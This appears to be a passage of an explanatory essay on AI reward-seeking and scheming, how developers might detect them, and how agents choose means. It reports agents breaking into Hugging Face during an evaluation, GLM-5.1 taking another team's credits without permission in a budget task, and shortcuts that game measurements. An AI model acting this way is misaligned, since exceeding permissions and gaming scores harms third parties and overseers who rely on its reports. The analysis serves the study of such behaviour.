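Redwood Research considers fitness-seeking plausible because it is a simple goal that works in every training task. A *schemer*, by contrast, seeks high scores to gain influence for some further purpose. Keeping track of that purpose never improves its behaviour in training, so training might remove the extra reasoning. Still, Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects real models to have mixed motives.

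Some versions are easier for developers to notice than others. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that seeks only immediate reward should accept, even if this means that nobody will deploy it, while one that seeks to influence deployment should decline. The test can fail if the model doesn't treat the offer as real. If developers train away every visible sign of reward-seeking, they may end up with a model that is better at avoiding notice.

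The danger again depends on the model's time horizon. A model that treats one short task as its whole episode has little time for an elaborate plan, but if it treats its entire deployment as one episode, taking control of how people score it might be worth the effort.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation scored them. One would expect this of fitness-seekers, but an agent might also study the scoring because it was unsure what would count as completing its task.

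A developer could separate these motives by telling an agent plainly that the user doesn't want what the scoring rewards. An agent that had treated the score as evidence of what the user wanted should follow the user, while one that pursues the score for its own sake should keep pursuing it. The result would be most informative if the agent believed that its behaviour in the test would still earn a score.

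### The same reasoning behind both kinds of means

The father in Newell and colleagues' example needed a battery to drive his son to nursery school. Means-ends analysis would find both telephoning the repair shop and taking a battery from a neighbour's car, since either would remove the obstacle equally well.

In the budget task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 acted alike until the last step. Both reduced their own team's services as far as the rules allowed, found that they were still 500 credits short, and requested an extension that wouldn't arrive in time. A company would want this persistence from an employee. GPT-5.5 then reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

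One difference between the two outcomes is who pays. By the earlier rule, a means is worth its cost when its discounted benefit exceeds c, the cost to the agent. If the means also does harm h to somebody else, the rule should be

γ × [V(improved) − V(unimproved)] > c + h.

An agent whose objective covers only its own team leaves out h, so using the other team's credits seems to have no downside. Adding h to the objective would help, but the agent may estimate h badly. For example, the other team may already have promised the credits to a project that doesn't appear in any of the files. If the agent asks the people who control the credits, it can rely on their knowledge instead of its own estimate. Asking also respects their right to refuse, even when the agent's estimate is correct.

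This is why an evaluator can't tell from the act alone whether it was acceptable. In the shortcut experiment, the same transfer of credits was equally useful in two variants, but it was legitimate in one and a violation in another. The evaluator also has to know what the agent had permission to do and whether it later told the truth about what it did.

Other means are unwanted because they improve the measurement without improving the result, as trivial tests do. A developer of the clinics' agent could therefore ask whether a means would still look worthwhile if an independent person measured the result.

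An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop when it has no permitted means left. In another part of the Gemini follow-up, agents that had tried the official route could complete the task by reporting what was blocking them. Of 18 runs, 14 ended with such a report and 4 with the shortcut. The clinics' company could similarly ask the agent to keep the program working or explain what prevents it.
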